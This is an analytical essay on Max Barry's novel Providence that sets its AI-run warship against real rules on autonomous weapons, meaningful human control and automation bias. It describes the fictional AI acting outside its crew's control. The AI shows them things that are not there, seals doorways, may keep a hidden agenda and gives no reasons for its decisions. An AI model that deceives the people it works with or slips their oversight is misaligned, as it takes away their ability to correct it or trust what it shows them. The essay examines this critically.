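# Max Barry's Providence: an AI-run warship and its figurehead crew

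## The story, the ship and the four people aboard

*Providence* is a science-fiction novel by the Australian writer Max Barry, which Putnam published in the United States on 31 March 2020. It follows four people on an enormous warship during a war against the salamanders, six-limbed aliens that live in hives in deep space. An artificial intelligence runs the ship. It picks the destination, finds the enemy and fires the weapons, while the crew make short videos for the public on Earth. Things go wrong about halfway through the book, and the four end up fighting for their lives without the ship. The account below gives away the whole plot.

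### Barry and where the novel came from

Barry came to fiction from marketing, which he told The Nerd Daily's *Q&A* taught him "how to manipulate people's perceptions and coerce decisions". His publisher, Penguin Random House, says he once worked at the technology company HP. In Hachette Australia's *5 Minutes with Max Barry* (2020), he says he gave up a good tech job at 25 to write full time, though he had published nothing. His first novel, *Syrup* (1999), was about marketing. *Jennifer Government* and *Company* followed. Book and Film Globe's *The Machines Will Save Us* describes both as novels about malevolent businesses that use their employees as pawns. To promote *Jennifer Government*, he built NationStates, an online game in which players run a country.

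He also programs as a hobby and has written several AIs. He told Publishers Weekly that tinkering with them showed him a machine mind-set that swings between "incredibly boneheaded and scarily efficient". A war run by a corporation's software was therefore a familiar subject. Spaceships and aliens were new to him, although he says in his *Providence Blog* (2021), on his website, that he had wanted to write about them since he was about fourteen.

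Barry has given more than one account of the book's origin. In the Nerd Daily interview, he describes soldiers on overseas deployments who never see fighting and pass the time playing video-game shooters. He supposes they are glad that nobody is shooting at them, but that some must want to do what they trained for and what people at home imagine they are doing. For Hachette Australia, he described a tank crew in the First Gulf War whose technology so outclassed the enemy's that the war did not feel quite real, "and then the tank broke down". An author's note at the back of the novel traces it to a story he wrote in high school. The soldiers and the tank crew are in similar situations, and the tank story gives the novel the shape of its plot, in which the crew are safe inside a machine for a long time and then lose it.

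*Providence* was released in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, so Barry could not go on his book tour. Instead, he made an online "battle simulator" to go with the novel. In *Four people are stuck on a spaceship and everything wants to eat them* (2020), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, one player reported that a second attempt allowed a few small detours but "nothing really changed until the end". The American paperback and a German translation came out in 2021.

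### First contact, Fornina Sirius and the new ships

The prologue of Barry's *Providence* is titled "Die Begegnung" ("The Encounter") in the 2021 German edition. Barry writes it in the second person, and "you" log in to an immersive recording, a longer version of one that everyone on Earth has already seen. It shows the *Coral Beach*, a small research vessel whose crew went into space to study how bacteria grow. For three days they have followed a brown rock, a little under a kilometre across and full of holes, that moves as if something were steering it. The rock turns towards them and later ejects five dark lumps, which settle on the hull and start to walk about.

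Four of the crew wait in the airlock, and their best weapon is a rod for igniting fuel. They open the outer door and two salamanders climb in. Maladanto, the leader, raises a hand in greeting. One of the salamanders lowers its head; he takes this for a bow and returns it. The salamander's face splits open and it spits a pellet of quark-gluon matter, in effect a tiny black hole, which crushes him. Bock, a biologist, picks up the rod and has a chance to strike, but hesitates because she wants to be certain before she kills the first intelligent life found beyond Earth. She and the other two in the airlock die too. The fifth crew member, de Veers, is alone at the controls with no weapons, trying to turn the vessel round and ram the rock, when the salamanders reach him.

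Nobody knows why the salamanders killed. Some people think the humans had strayed into salamander territory. Others think the creatures are mindless, or that they took something Maladanto did for a threat. Viewers finish the recording knowing only that they want to kill as many salamanders as possible, so the video has built public support for a war before the main story begins.

That support does not last. The salamanders win a battle at Fornina Sirius, and a handful of traumatised survivors drift home, according to the publisher's blurb on Goodreads' *Providence* page. A blog review, *Providence by Max Barry* (2020), instead describes Jackson, later the captain in the story, as the only survivor. According to the same review, the company that makes the AI for the ships' systems blamed the human crews for recognising the threat too slowly. The reviewer remarks that it could as easily have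 blamed the AI, but there was no profit in that. The military and its contractors then adopted a new goal, which the blurb calls "zero-casualty warfare", to be achieved with the Providence class, battleships under the complete control of AI. Redfern Jon Barrett, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, gives their cost as 22% of the planet's total GDP.

### The launch

The main story starts seven years after first contact, as the fifth of these ships is about to leave. In the first chapter, *The Launch*, the crew are in make-up chairs, and someone is worried about an eyebrow. Two billion people will watch the ceremony, and about 85,000 have come in person. Len, the crew's handler from Service, the military organisation that runs the war, tells them to wave to their families even if they have already said goodbye, because this is the goodbye "people see". Two empty seats will represent the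 dead brothers of Anders, the weapons officer. Len has had the flags arranged so that a camera can show the crew with the Stars and Stripes behind them and the ship overhead. The ship is only a pinprick from the ground, and visible only at night, so the image will get "a few filters and adjustments".

Len also rehearses the crew's answer for when an admiral asks whether they are up to the job. Gilly, the crew's technical man, says the job is simple: the ship detects salamanders, the four go to their stations, and "we pound everything in a thousand-mile radius into bite-size pieces". Len wants something more uplifting. Beanfield, whose job is handling people, offers a line about repaying the faith of nine billion people in two hundred countries. Len likes it but asks her to drop the countries, since some of the allies have not paid their share of the ship. He then calls them the best "troop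 of performing monkeys" he has ever had and tells them their real jobs can now begin.

### The ship

The ship is three miles long and weighs a little over a million tons. A hundred people and tens of thousands of drones spent two years building it in high orbit. From the shuttle, the crew see a section for fabricating materials, batteries of lasers, flat sensor arrays, housings for electrostatic armour, and the cube-shaped mass projector, one of the main guns. To travel between stars, the ship burns its engines for about a month until it is fast enough for a "hard skip", a jump whose physics Barry doesn't explain.

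Very little of the ship is for people. The airlock takes one person at a time, and the corridors are low and full of cable. Each cabin has a bunk, a desk and a sink that fold into the walls. Anders complains that a ship that long could have spared them ten more inches. Gilly is sure there is an engineering reason. Beanfield says it is for appearances, so that taxpayers watching at home do not think they have bought a cruise liner. The crew wear "film", a clear band across the upper face that displays information and lets them talk to one another and interact with the ship. They also carry a survival core, a box on the back that wraps the wearer in a thin suit and helmet if the hull fails. Gilly considers the core pointless, since anything that could get through the hull would kill them all.

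The ship is meant to maintain itself, using small crab-like robots that weld whatever breaks. But the same faults come back about three days later, and Gilly spends hours shooing the robots away from leaking pipes so that he can look for the cause.

Reviews and publicity often call the vessel *Providence* or *Providence Five*. Five is its number in the series, though a sister ship has a proper name, *Sword of Iowa*. The crew just call it "the ship". Barry confirms on his blog that it must have a name and that readers never learn it. He wanted it to feel like part of the environment, as "the earth" or "the air" does, and he encourages readers to treat one ship, all the ships and the corporation that makes them as a single entity. The novel's epigraph uses "Providence" in an older sense. In it, the seventeenth-century English clergyman John Flavel assures readers that Providence is wiser than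 they are and has arranged things better for them than they could have by choosing for themselves.

### Two years of easy killing

At first the ship skips into empty space. Once it finds the enemy, it wins without effort. Shelf Awareness' *Providence* (2020) reports that hundreds of thousands of salamanders die before they can put up a fight. The mission is meant to last four years, and for the first two the crew's days have little to do with their official duties.

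| Person | Title | What the title promises | How the days go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolene Jackson | Captain (Command) | Commanding the ship | Keeping up the look of a disciplined crew |
| Paul Anders | Weapons Officer | Fighting the battles | Throwing ninja stars at Gilly |
| Isiah "Gilly" Gilligan | Intel | Studying the enemy, keeping systems running | Chasing small faults and solving puzzles |
| Talia Beanfield | Life Officer | Looking after the crew's welfare | Getting upbeat videos out of the other three |

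In battle they do go to their stations and strap in, but the AI has already settled what to attack and how.

Jackson is close to forty, ten years older than the others, and a war hero because of Fornina Sirius. She does not trust the software, and *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Providence by Max Barry* (2020) describes her as dreaming of taking control from it. Anders has lost most of his family. Two brothers died fighting in the war, a third killed himself, and their father drank himself to death. Anders is also claustrophobic, yet he agreed to spend four years aboard the ship. The game with the sharpened stars starts as relief from boredom and puts both players in the ship's automatic medical bay. Gilly, the youngest at 26, is the only civilian. He works for Surplex, the company that built the ship, and his loyalty shows early, when Anders grumbles that they should have skipped somewhere else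 and Gilly tells him not to question something smarter than he is.

Beanfield is also the crew's secret psychologist, according to Di Filippo, and tracks the behaviour and mental health of the other three. In notes for the audiobook's narrator, Barry writes that Beanfield is "always faking it a little" because she has to observe the people she lives with, and that she is coping with the isolation less well than she believes.

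The crew's most important job, in Service's view, is recording clips, the short videos that all four make for their followers on Earth. Beanfield reminds the others to file them before any big moment, such as leaving the solar system. When Anders asks how long they must keep this up, she answers, "Forever." Service needs the clips because people on Earth are paying for a war with no visible end, against an enemy nobody has met since the *Coral Beach* except to fight. The Complete Review observes that a human face at the front makes the program easier to sell to them. Fantasy Literature quotes a line from the novel on this point: "The real war isn't out there. It's down here." The clips also mislead viewers. Before the mission, Gilly knew Anders from his videos as calm and self-assured, but over shared meals he finds a manic man who "just went still for cameras". The publicity also says that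 salamanders hate humans, though no human knows what motivates them.

### The Violet Zone and the fight on the ground

Then the ship heads for the Violet Zone, which has no beacons and no communication with Earth. One reader on Goodreads says the stay lasts six months. The aim is to go farther than anyone has gone, find where the salamanders come from and perhaps destroy it. Nobody at home can now watch the clips, so the crew lose the one job that the AI could not do for them.

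The trouble comes from several directions. Salamanders attack in masses, and most of what they try fails, but whatever works they all begin to do. Gilly has been studying how they pass information back to the hive even after they die. Their new tactics become a mortal threat just as Anders is growing more erratic and the ship stops behaving as the crew expect. It shows them things that are not there, and doorways and access points vanish. Diana Iozzia, who reviewed an advance copy on Goodreads, writes that the crew shut down an AI that had become "too protective and powerful" and then had to fight to survive. (Whether it was protecting them, and whether anyone aboard could have known, is a matter for later.)

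For roughly the last third of the book, the ship is gone and the crew are stranded on a planet with crushing gravity, where salamanders pour out of holes in the ground. The captain finally has something to command, and Anders gets an enormous gun that he aims himself. Barrett notes that the humans also kill salamanders that pose no danger to them, including young ones. Gilly is held captive behind walls of resin and talks with a salamander, which nobody has managed since the war began. One Goodreads reader complains that the first human to try it succeeds within hours.

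In the novel's bleak explanation for the war, people and salamanders fight because their genes differ, and individuals on both sides are disposable bodies for those genes. What either side thinks or feels makes no difference. Barry broadly stands by this. He told Publishers Weekly that the struggle for survival "really is that simple", but added that it doesn't explain who people are or what they value, because they care about more than survival.

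The ship returns in the final pages. Barrett says the crew turn out to be a good team after all and that Anders is indispensable to the others' survival, while another reader mentions last-minute altruism. None of these reviewers names the dead or the survivors. Iozzia comes closest. She sees the "semblance" of a "final girl", the horror-film convention in which one woman outlasts everyone else, but does not say which of the two women she means. A reader answering a query in Goodreads' *Questions About Providence* thinks the last chapter returns to the second person, which the prologue used to address a member of the public watching the *Coral Beach* video.

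## The crew's control compared with real rules for autonomous weapons

The four people aboard have the same titles as officers on a human-run warship, but those titles give them little control. This is clearest in a single attack, from the moment the ship is fast enough to skip until the guns fire.

### One attack, step by step

Thirty-three days out, over a meal, Jackson surprises the others by announcing that the ship is fast enough for a hard skip. Anders wonders where they will go and suggests that the *Sword of Iowa*, bogged down in a region called Orange Zone, might want help. Gilly thinks two Providences in one zone would be a waste. Barry then calls the discussion speculation. The ship takes in more data than any of them can imagine, and it picks both the time and the place. Nobody puts Anders's suggestion to the ship or acts as if they could.

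The crew will hear of the choice once the ship has made it. They will then have just enough time to scramble down a cramped corridor to their stations and strap in. The notice lets them protect themselves, but it leaves no time to ask whether the destination is the right place to attack.

The first skips end in empty space. Gilly expects this, because the ship can search better once it has data from a first battle. A week later, Anders sends Gilly a clip of the *Sword of Iowa* releasing a million tiny drones to pick a hive apart. He tells Gilly they should have gone there, but his complaint reaches no one else.

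In the German edition, when the alarm comes the next day, Gilly is on F Deck in overalls, a helmet and heavy gloves, fighting a pipe that keeps leaking steam into the corridor. The walls turn orange and a siren sounds. His film displays the word "alarm" three times, then a message that the enemy is approaching and an instruction to man his station. He gets no prompt to confirm that these are salamanders or to decide whether to engage them. Although he is the ship's intelligence officer, he finds out about the enemy at the same time and in the same way as everyone else.

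The four then go to separate posts, Beanfield to Life, Anders to Weapons, Jackson to Command and Gilly to the back, where he can feel the engines. They have practised this in hundreds of simulations, inside mock-ups that Service built in hangars. When Gilly summarised the job before the launch, he went straight from the seats to the guns, without mentioning anything a person does in between.

The reviewers' accounts of the battles don't fill that gap. According to the blog review *Providence by Max Barry*, the ship decides for itself which weapons to fire, the one thing Anders is supposed to do, going by his title. Book and Film Globe says that the ship makes all the tactical decisions and that the crew are only "nominally responsible" for their departments. FanFiAddict calls them "virtual prisoners" of the AI.

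It is harder to tell whether the crew could stop an attack. Di Filippo calls them "operational backups", which suggests that they could take over if the AI failed. But Jackson, the captain, dreams of taking control, which suggests that she doesn't already have it. According to one reader on Goodreads, the crew eventually shut the AI down, so there must be some way to turn it off. But the AI also steers, repairs and defends the ship, so shutting it down to stop one attack would leave the ship undefended in the middle of a battle.

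### In, on or out of the loop

People who debate real autonomous weapons describe these differences with three terms, which the campaign group Human Rights Watch set out in *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person commands it to, as when a drone's crew release a missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks targets and fires by itself, but a person watches and can override it. The Phalanx gun on many warships can work like this, shooting at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

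Barry's ship belongs in the last group, though imperfectly. Its crew members are out of the loop but aboard the weapon, with stations, displays and a view of the battle. They can watch, as a person on the loop does, but they have no power to override the AI, except very crudely if the off switch counts. The terms also describe single attacks, whereas the ship's AI also chooses which part of space to fight in. Even a person who approved every shot would have no say in that choice.

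The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to cover what the loop terms miss. The British organisation Article 36 brought it into the debate in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed its requirements. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the system, the aim and the surroundings. There has to be time for human judgement and a chance to step in, and somebody has to be accountable for the result. They warned that people who press a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, are not in control. By that standard, Surplex would change almost nothing by putting a fire button at Anders's station, because he would have only an orange wall for information and a few seconds to think.

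Someone higher up might still have control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that the controller need not be the person nearest the weapon. They required instead that the system respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its actions be traceable to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands it and accepts responsibility for it. An admiral or an engineer could meet the second requirement even though the crew cannot.

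Accounts of the novel differ on whether people or the AI make the largest decision of the mission. According to FanFiAddict, a message from base sends the ship into the Violet Zone, which would leave that decision with people on Earth. In the blurb of the German edition, the AI itself decides to attack the salamanders' main base. The second version fits the rest of the book better. Strange Horizons quotes a passage from the novel that describes the AI as "software that wrote itself", and Barrett's review there adds that algorithms also run the corporations. Barry considers the ship and Surplex a single entity. Responsibility for the guns therefore traces back past the four crew members to Surplex, which is also run by software.

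### Barry's case for the machine gunner

Barry does not think taking people off the guns is a mistake. He told The Nerd Daily that computers are plainly better than people at many things, "like aiming". He said he could hardly believe that science fiction still has humans aiming guns by hand when that barely happens in real life now, and that nobody in 2200 will rely on "a stupid fallible human" to do it. He told Publishers Weekly that people like to imagine that a war, especially one against aliens, would be a personal fight, but "in reality our technology will fight it for us", with drones and computer-guided weapons that put no soldiers at risk.

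He exaggerates a little, since infantry still aim their own rifles, but he is surely right about a battleship fighting across a thousand miles of space. No human gunner could track that many targets, and hesitation can be fatal, as it is in the prologue, where Bock dies because she wants to be sure before she strikes.

But aiming is only the last part of what the ship does. Navies have used computers for decades to point guns at targets that a person has chosen. The ship also chooses the target and decides whether to fight, and Barry's argument about accuracy does not show that a computer should do either. Bock's problem was deciding whether to kill, which a better targeting system would not have solved.

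Barry's view of war also suggests an argument against waiting for human approval. He told The Nerd Daily that war is a necessary evil, but always terrible, corrupt and unjust. He had been listening to history podcasts and was struck by how often an advanced civilisation meets a more brutal one and is annihilated. In his account, the side willing to commit the worst atrocities sometimes wins, and afterwards nobody cares how good the loser's judicial system was. Anyone who believes this will see a pause for human approval as a handicap that a less scrupulous enemy won't accept. Real governments have the same worry, which is the main reason they struggle to agree on limits for autonomous weapons.

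### A directive, a treaty negotiation and a ship with no bunks

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, when the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department published a new version in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although newspapers have often reported that it does. The judgment can consist of deciding when, where and why to switch the weapon on, so a fully autonomous warship could in principle comply.

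Barry's ship would have trouble meeting the 2023 text's detailed requirements. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask for further instructions. The ship's mission lasts four years, and no one aboard mentions a boundary. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Tests must also show that the weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts. This last requirement addresses the central problem in the novel, where the salamanders constantly adapt.

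Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they go into service. The directive makes an exception for supervised systems that defend a crewed vessel against sudden or overwhelming attack, provided that they target objects such as missiles. Barry's warship does not qualify, even though it has four people aboard and a swarm attacking it, because it seeks out living targets and its crew do not supervise it.

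International talks have moved more slowly. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2023 its member states gave a group of government experts until the treaty's 2026 review conference to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In its 2025 draft, the group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it, including limits on the kinds of target and on how long and how widely a weapon may operate. Under the draft, as under the American directive, people would exercise control mostly through decisions they make before the shooting starts. In the novel, people could have control only at that stage, because the crew have none once they are under way.

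The closest real counterpart to Barry's ship is the USX-1 *Defiant*, a much smaller vessel that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, christened in August 2025. It is 180 feet long and displaces about 240 tons. Its designers assumed that nobody would be aboard at sea, so they left out the bunks, galley and passageways. It can navigate without a person and is meant to run for long periods without repairs, using spare capacity to work around failures. DARPA built it to test those abilities, not to let a computer choose whom to attack, and any weapon the Navy fitted to it would come under the directive.

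The crew quarters on Barry's ship look odd beside *Defiant*. Builders save a great deal by leaving people out of a vessel that can do without them. Surplex still included four cabins, a mess table and four stations in a ship whose AI does everything the stations are for. Gilly is sure that the corridors are cramped for an engineering reason, although a ship that needs no crew has no engineering reason to have corridors.

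### Who takes the blame, and who takes the credit

The reason is public relations. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), a study of accidents in which people shared control with automated systems. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what the technology did. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

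One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, put the aircraft into a stall. Public discussion focused on their errors. Elish pointed out that years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that the system handed over control at the worst possible moment. She objected to attributing the whole disaster to the last human to touch the controls, though she did not claim that the pilots did everything right.

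Fornina Sirius fits this pattern well. According to the blog review, an AI already ran the ships' systems there, but its maker, Surplex, blamed the defeat on slow humans. Elish's operators usually keep their jobs in some form, with more training or more warnings. Surplex went further, because blaming the humans both protected its old product and helped it sell a new ship that left them out of the decisions. Earth spent more than a fifth of its output on the new ships.

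The public was ready to believe that human error was to blame at Fornina Sirius because people already tended to look for it. In the prologue, members of the public watch the *Coral Beach* crew die and feel an urge to find the mistake. They think that Esperanza is standing half a step too far back, or that Bock should be at the inner door, and that some change would have led to a different outcome. Perhaps nothing the five scientists did could have saved them.

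Jackson complicates the comparison with Elish's operators, who lose their reputations. She comes home a war hero, and Service gives her the captaincy of its newest ship. The company blames human crews in general but not their famous survivor. She still feels the blame in private. Shelf Awareness describes her as consumed by trauma and regret over the battle, and the job she accepts is a constant reminder of the official verdict, because the ship she commands takes no orders from her.

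On the new ship, by contrast, the crew get the credit for what the AI does. The AI wins the battles, and the crew's clips present its victories as theirs. Mond (2020), in *Ian Mond Reviews Providence by Max Barry and Hearts of Oak*, quotes the novel's explanation that the four are aboard not because they are good soldiers but "because they made a good feed. They sold a good war." According to the German blurb, nobody on Earth knows that the ship can fly without them. If the ship started losing, an audience that believes Anders fires the guns would also believe that he missed, and a company that has already blamed one crew would have reason to blame another. Barry never shows this happening, but the crew have spent two years recording clips that could be used against them.

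Barry has a similar worry about AI. In a 2021 blog post, he compared the risk from a super-intelligent machine to climate change. In both cases, he argued, people know how to avoid a catastrophe, but powerful people and companies would have to act against their short-term interests. The danger, he wrote, is not that we can't stop such a machine but "that we'll choose not to". He was writing about superintelligence rather than weapons, but Surplex's conduct after Fornina Sirius is a fair illustration, because the company offered to take control of the fleet and a frightened public paid, rather than an AI seizing it.

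### An enemy with no human civilians

Most of the real argument about autonomous weapons concerns judgements the ship hardly ever has to make. The laws of war require an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, to spare those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and to hold back when the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. Critics doubt that software can make such judgements in a crowded city, where a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer. The ship's task is much easier because salamanders look nothing like people and live where no people do. Gilly's plan to bombard everything within a thousand miles would be a war crime in almost any sea on Earth, but out there it hits only salamanders. The risk to friendly forces is also small if, as Gilly assumes, the Providences stay in separate zones.

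The novel does not remove the problem completely. Barrett notes that it clearly distinguishes between aliens that fight, those that do not, and the young. The review also complains that the book approves of killing them all, which is a moral objection. For the question of control, it matters more that nobody gave the ship a reason to tell them apart. Service wants every salamander dead, so an AI that kills without discriminating is doing what its owners asked. Salamanders also cannot surrender to it, since for most of the book the two sides cannot communicate.

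This limits what readers can learn from the story about real weapons. If a government used a system like this in a human war and it killed civilians, such as a fishing crew, the government would have to explain the deaths, and people would immediately demand that someone be held responsible. Service faces no such demand, so it can remove the crew from every decision without hearing complaints from those its weapons kill. The only humans with a reason to object are the four crew members aboard.

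## Whether the ship can be understood or trusted

The ship gives no reasons for its decisions, and the crew would need those reasons to object to one. It can sound an alarm and send them to their stations, but Barry told Publishers Weekly that it has no way of speaking to them. They can only guess at its thinking by watching what it does.

### Why nobody can read the ship

In a passage that Strange Horizons quotes, a character explains that the software wrote itself and thinks in a way no human language could express. Communication between the software and humans would be like trying to tell your white blood cells to fight an infection. Even if you could reach them physically, there would be "no overlap in how you convey meaning or understand motivations". The comparison seems to cast the crew as the cells, small defenders inside a body that doesn't know they exist.

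"Software that wrote itself" is a loose description of machine learning, in which engineers write a procedure for adjusting a huge set of numbers and a computer runs it until the results are good. Nobody writes the resulting rules. Gilly knows the ship's design intimately and works for Surplex, the company that built it, but this doesn't help him much because Surplex would have no instructions explaining why the ship skipped to one zone rather than another.

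The same character claims that the ship "doesn't even really know we're here". This is harder to accept, because if nobody can tell what the ship is thinking, nobody can tell that it is unaware of the crew. In Barry's first chapter, Gilly puts on his film and the word HELLO appears on his closet, above the sink and on the door. The greeting is weak evidence that the ship knows he is there, since a motion-sensing light also responds to people without knowing anything about them.

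The crew also have no easy way to check what the ship shows them, because they see much of the ship through film, which is part of its own equipment. When the film starts showing things that aren't there, they have little to compare it with. The pipes keep failing after the robots mend them, which looks like bad maintenance, but the leaks may exist to keep Gilly occupied. M. A. Orthofer, who reviewed the novel for the Complete Review, writes that the others know Gilly's repairs are pointless because the AI and its robots fix anything that needs fixing, and that the AI must surely have expected Gilly to work this out at some point. Gilly can't tell from a leaking pipe whether the ship is incompetent or managing his mood.

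### Reading motives into it

Barry told The Nerd Daily that the most important thing about the AI is that it's "different", and that his characters keep wrongly attributing human emotions and motives to it. He thinks people do this because they are storytellers who want everything to have a "why" and a moral. They do it to aliens, machines and "even, maybe, other people", and he thinks much of it is delusion.

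The characters read human intentions into aliens and machines from the first scene, when Maladanto returns what he takes for a salamander's bow and dies. In the German edition, the pipe that Gilly is struggling with when the first alarm sounds keeps "trying" to fill the corridor with steam. The crew's guesses about the cramped corridors also reflect their jobs, with Gilly thinking of engineering and Beanfield of publicity. Barry told The Nerd Daily that since the characters can't know what the aliens or the ship are thinking, he wanted their guesses to show readers what the characters are like.

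Reviewers disagree about the ship. Di Filippo describes the AI as very clever but not self-aware. Mond mentions a "possibly homicidal AI protecting its core functions" and calls the ship's motivations cold and calculated. Christopher Farnsworth, in Book and Film Globe, compares sending it into battle to sending out a very dangerous Roomba. The Sunday Times, which Barry quotes in *Reviews & Praise* on his website, found it "as indifferent and unreadable as any alien enemy". The publisher's blurb on Barrett's review copy refers to the ship as "she" and says "she's got her own plans". Barry told Publishers Weekly that the AI might be essentially what existed in 2020 on a bigger scale, or might be something new, and that readers would reach their own conclusions.

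It still makes sense to talk about the ship's aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as if it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. In the same way, the crew can reasonably predict that the ship will look for salamanders and attack them. They go wrong when they add loyalty or spite, because the ship's behaviour can be explained without either.

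### The case for obeying the ship

When Gilly tells Anders not to question the ship, he is relying on an argument that the characters make only in pieces. Put together, it looks like this:

1. The ship weighs far more information than any person could, and makes better decisions as a result.
2. Since the Providence ships arrived, crews have stopped dying.
3. Nobody aboard can check the ship's reasons.

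It follows that a crew member who disagrees with the ship is probably wrong and should go along with it. Gilly can also use the point about checking to support this conclusion, though it may look like a reason for distrust. A person who can't follow the ship's reasoning can't look for a mistake in it, so they would be overruling a successful machine on a hunch.

Jackson rejects the argument at the start. Her rule, which Orthofer quotes, is that software should have no part in command, and she would rather have no computer than depend on one she doesn't trust. The ship can use data to find the hives and work out how to destroy them, but data can't show that the ship shares the crew's goals, or how many crew members it would sacrifice to achieve them. Barry also puts the claim that the ship's decisions are better than any human's in a chapter told from the point of view of Gilly, a Surplex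 employee. Still, Jackson goes too far in preferring no computer at all. Four people couldn't operate a three-mile warship in battle by hand, and crews died in large numbers before the new ships came. A more modest rule, in which software advises and people command, would address her worry about trust while keeping the computer.

The safety record is the best evidence for Gilly's side. "Before Providences, people used to die a lot," he says, and now they don't. But some of the improvement is due to the small crews. Each ship carries four people, so the five ships in the class put only twenty lives at risk. The crew also know about the other ships mostly through Service, which edits what the public sees and needs good news. And a clean record is possible even when the risk is fairly high. If the chance of losing a ship in each battle were one in ten, the fleet would still have about a 4% chance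 of fighting thirty battles without a loss.

That calculation assumes every battle is equally dangerous, but in the novel they get harder. A character notices that nearly everything the salamanders try works better than before, which "shouldn't be possible, because we leave no survivors". The ship won its earlier battles against salamanders that had not yet learned these tactics, in zones where it had contact with Earth. In the Violet Zone it has neither advantage. Its record is still some evidence that it fights well, but that evidence is weakest there, where the crew most need to rely on it.

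Because the crew can't check the ship's reasons, they also get no warning when those reasons are bad. If a human captain gave an order because of a misread chart, an officer could check the chart for the mistake. The crew can't tell a brilliant decision by the ship from a disastrous one until they see the results. Anders tries judging by results early on, when he asks Gilly why such a clever ship can't find anyone to shoot at, but he then says he doesn't want a real answer.

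The vanishing doorways show how hard it would be to judge the ship by its results. By the time they vanish, according to Orthofer, Anders has become destructive to himself, the others and the ship. A ship protecting its crew might well shut him out of places where he could do damage, but so might a faulty ship, or one indifferent to whether the crew lived. The Goodreads reader Diana Iozzia thinks the AI had become too protective. She may be right, but nobody aboard could have known this before they shut the AI down. They had to weigh the risk of obeying a broken ship against the risk of switching off a working one, with almost no evidence about either.

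### What people do with a machine's advice

Gilly's attitude resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After they gave a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI, and Horowitz and Kahn looked at who then changed their answer.

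How much people relied on the algorithm depended on their knowledge of AI and the difficulty of the task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The experiment is a couple of years old, and its participants had less everyday contact with AI than people have today, so the exact pattern may have changed.

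Gilly does not fit the curve very well. He knows more about AI than anyone else aboard, yet he tells others not to question it. His job may explain this better than his knowledge does, since doubting the ship would mean doubting his employer. The participants could also look at the aircraft again and form their own opinion, whereas the crew see only the decision.

### Four people who should not be there

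The one software decision the crew can examine closely is their own selection for the ship. In the van on launch day, Gilly reassures himself that he is where he is supposed to be, because a demanding "software-guided selection process" chose the four of them from among the best in their fields. Getting to know the others gives him reason to doubt this.

Anders is claustrophobic, and the ship's corridors are so narrow that he can barely turn around in them. He had made it clear that he was unsuited to the job, and in the last months before departure he kept expecting someone to call his selection a mistake, but nobody did. Jackson has severe trauma from her last battle and distrusts the software she must live with. Beanfield is supposed to treat everyone else's problems, but Farnsworth describes her as "an open wound of need and insecurity". Gilly is stable enough, but the AI can do his job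 better than he can.

Perhaps the software made a mistake in choosing the crew. Orthofer writes that no rational human would send these four into space together for four years, and Anders's behaviour supports that. A mistake would be alarming for the crew, who are trusting their lives to software of the same general kind. But random error would probably have produced a duller group. Gilly notices how neatly the others fit their parts in the press, with Jackson as the war hero, Anders as the "tortured dreamboat" and Beanfield as the charming socialite. Len tells him that even his "bumbling obliviousness to protocol" can be endearing.

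Publicity explains all of this. Anders's dead brothers make him a liability in a confined space, but they are useful publicity at the launch ceremony. Barrett observes that Jackson's awkwardness with social media makes her more relatable to the public. If the software was meant to find four people whom viewers would follow for years, it did well. But in the Violet Zone the clips can't reach anyone, so a crew chosen only for publicity has no purpose there.

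Orthofer also raises the possibility that the choice was inspired and the AI was planning far ahead. Farnsworth is surer of this. He refers to the AI's "hidden agenda" and finds that "everyone behaves exactly within the AI's expected tolerances", including when things go wrong. Barrett thinks Barry lost his nerve, because the novel spends two-thirds of its length suggesting that the crew are there for show, then reveals them to be a good team who were not chosen just for their social media appeal.

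The AI need not have planned in much detail or foreseen everything the four did, just as an engineered part can vary within its tolerance and still work. It might have picked people for the one terrible week when the ship was gone, and accepted that they would be miserable for the two years before it. Anders is a danger aboard the ship but very useful on a planet full of salamanders, and Jackson's distrust of software is an advantage once the software has failed. This would also explain why a sensible recruiter, who would usually plan for ordinary days, would have turned them down.

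This attractive theory depends heavily on hindsight. If Anders had killed the others with a ninja star, nobody would credit the AI with foresight, and if he had stayed calm for four years, a believer could have called that the plan as well. Publicity explains the selection with less guesswork, since Service plainly wanted good clips and got them, though the two aims are compatible. Neither explanation gives the crew much comfort. Whether the software used them as entertainers or as backups for a disaster, it left them to find out for themselves.

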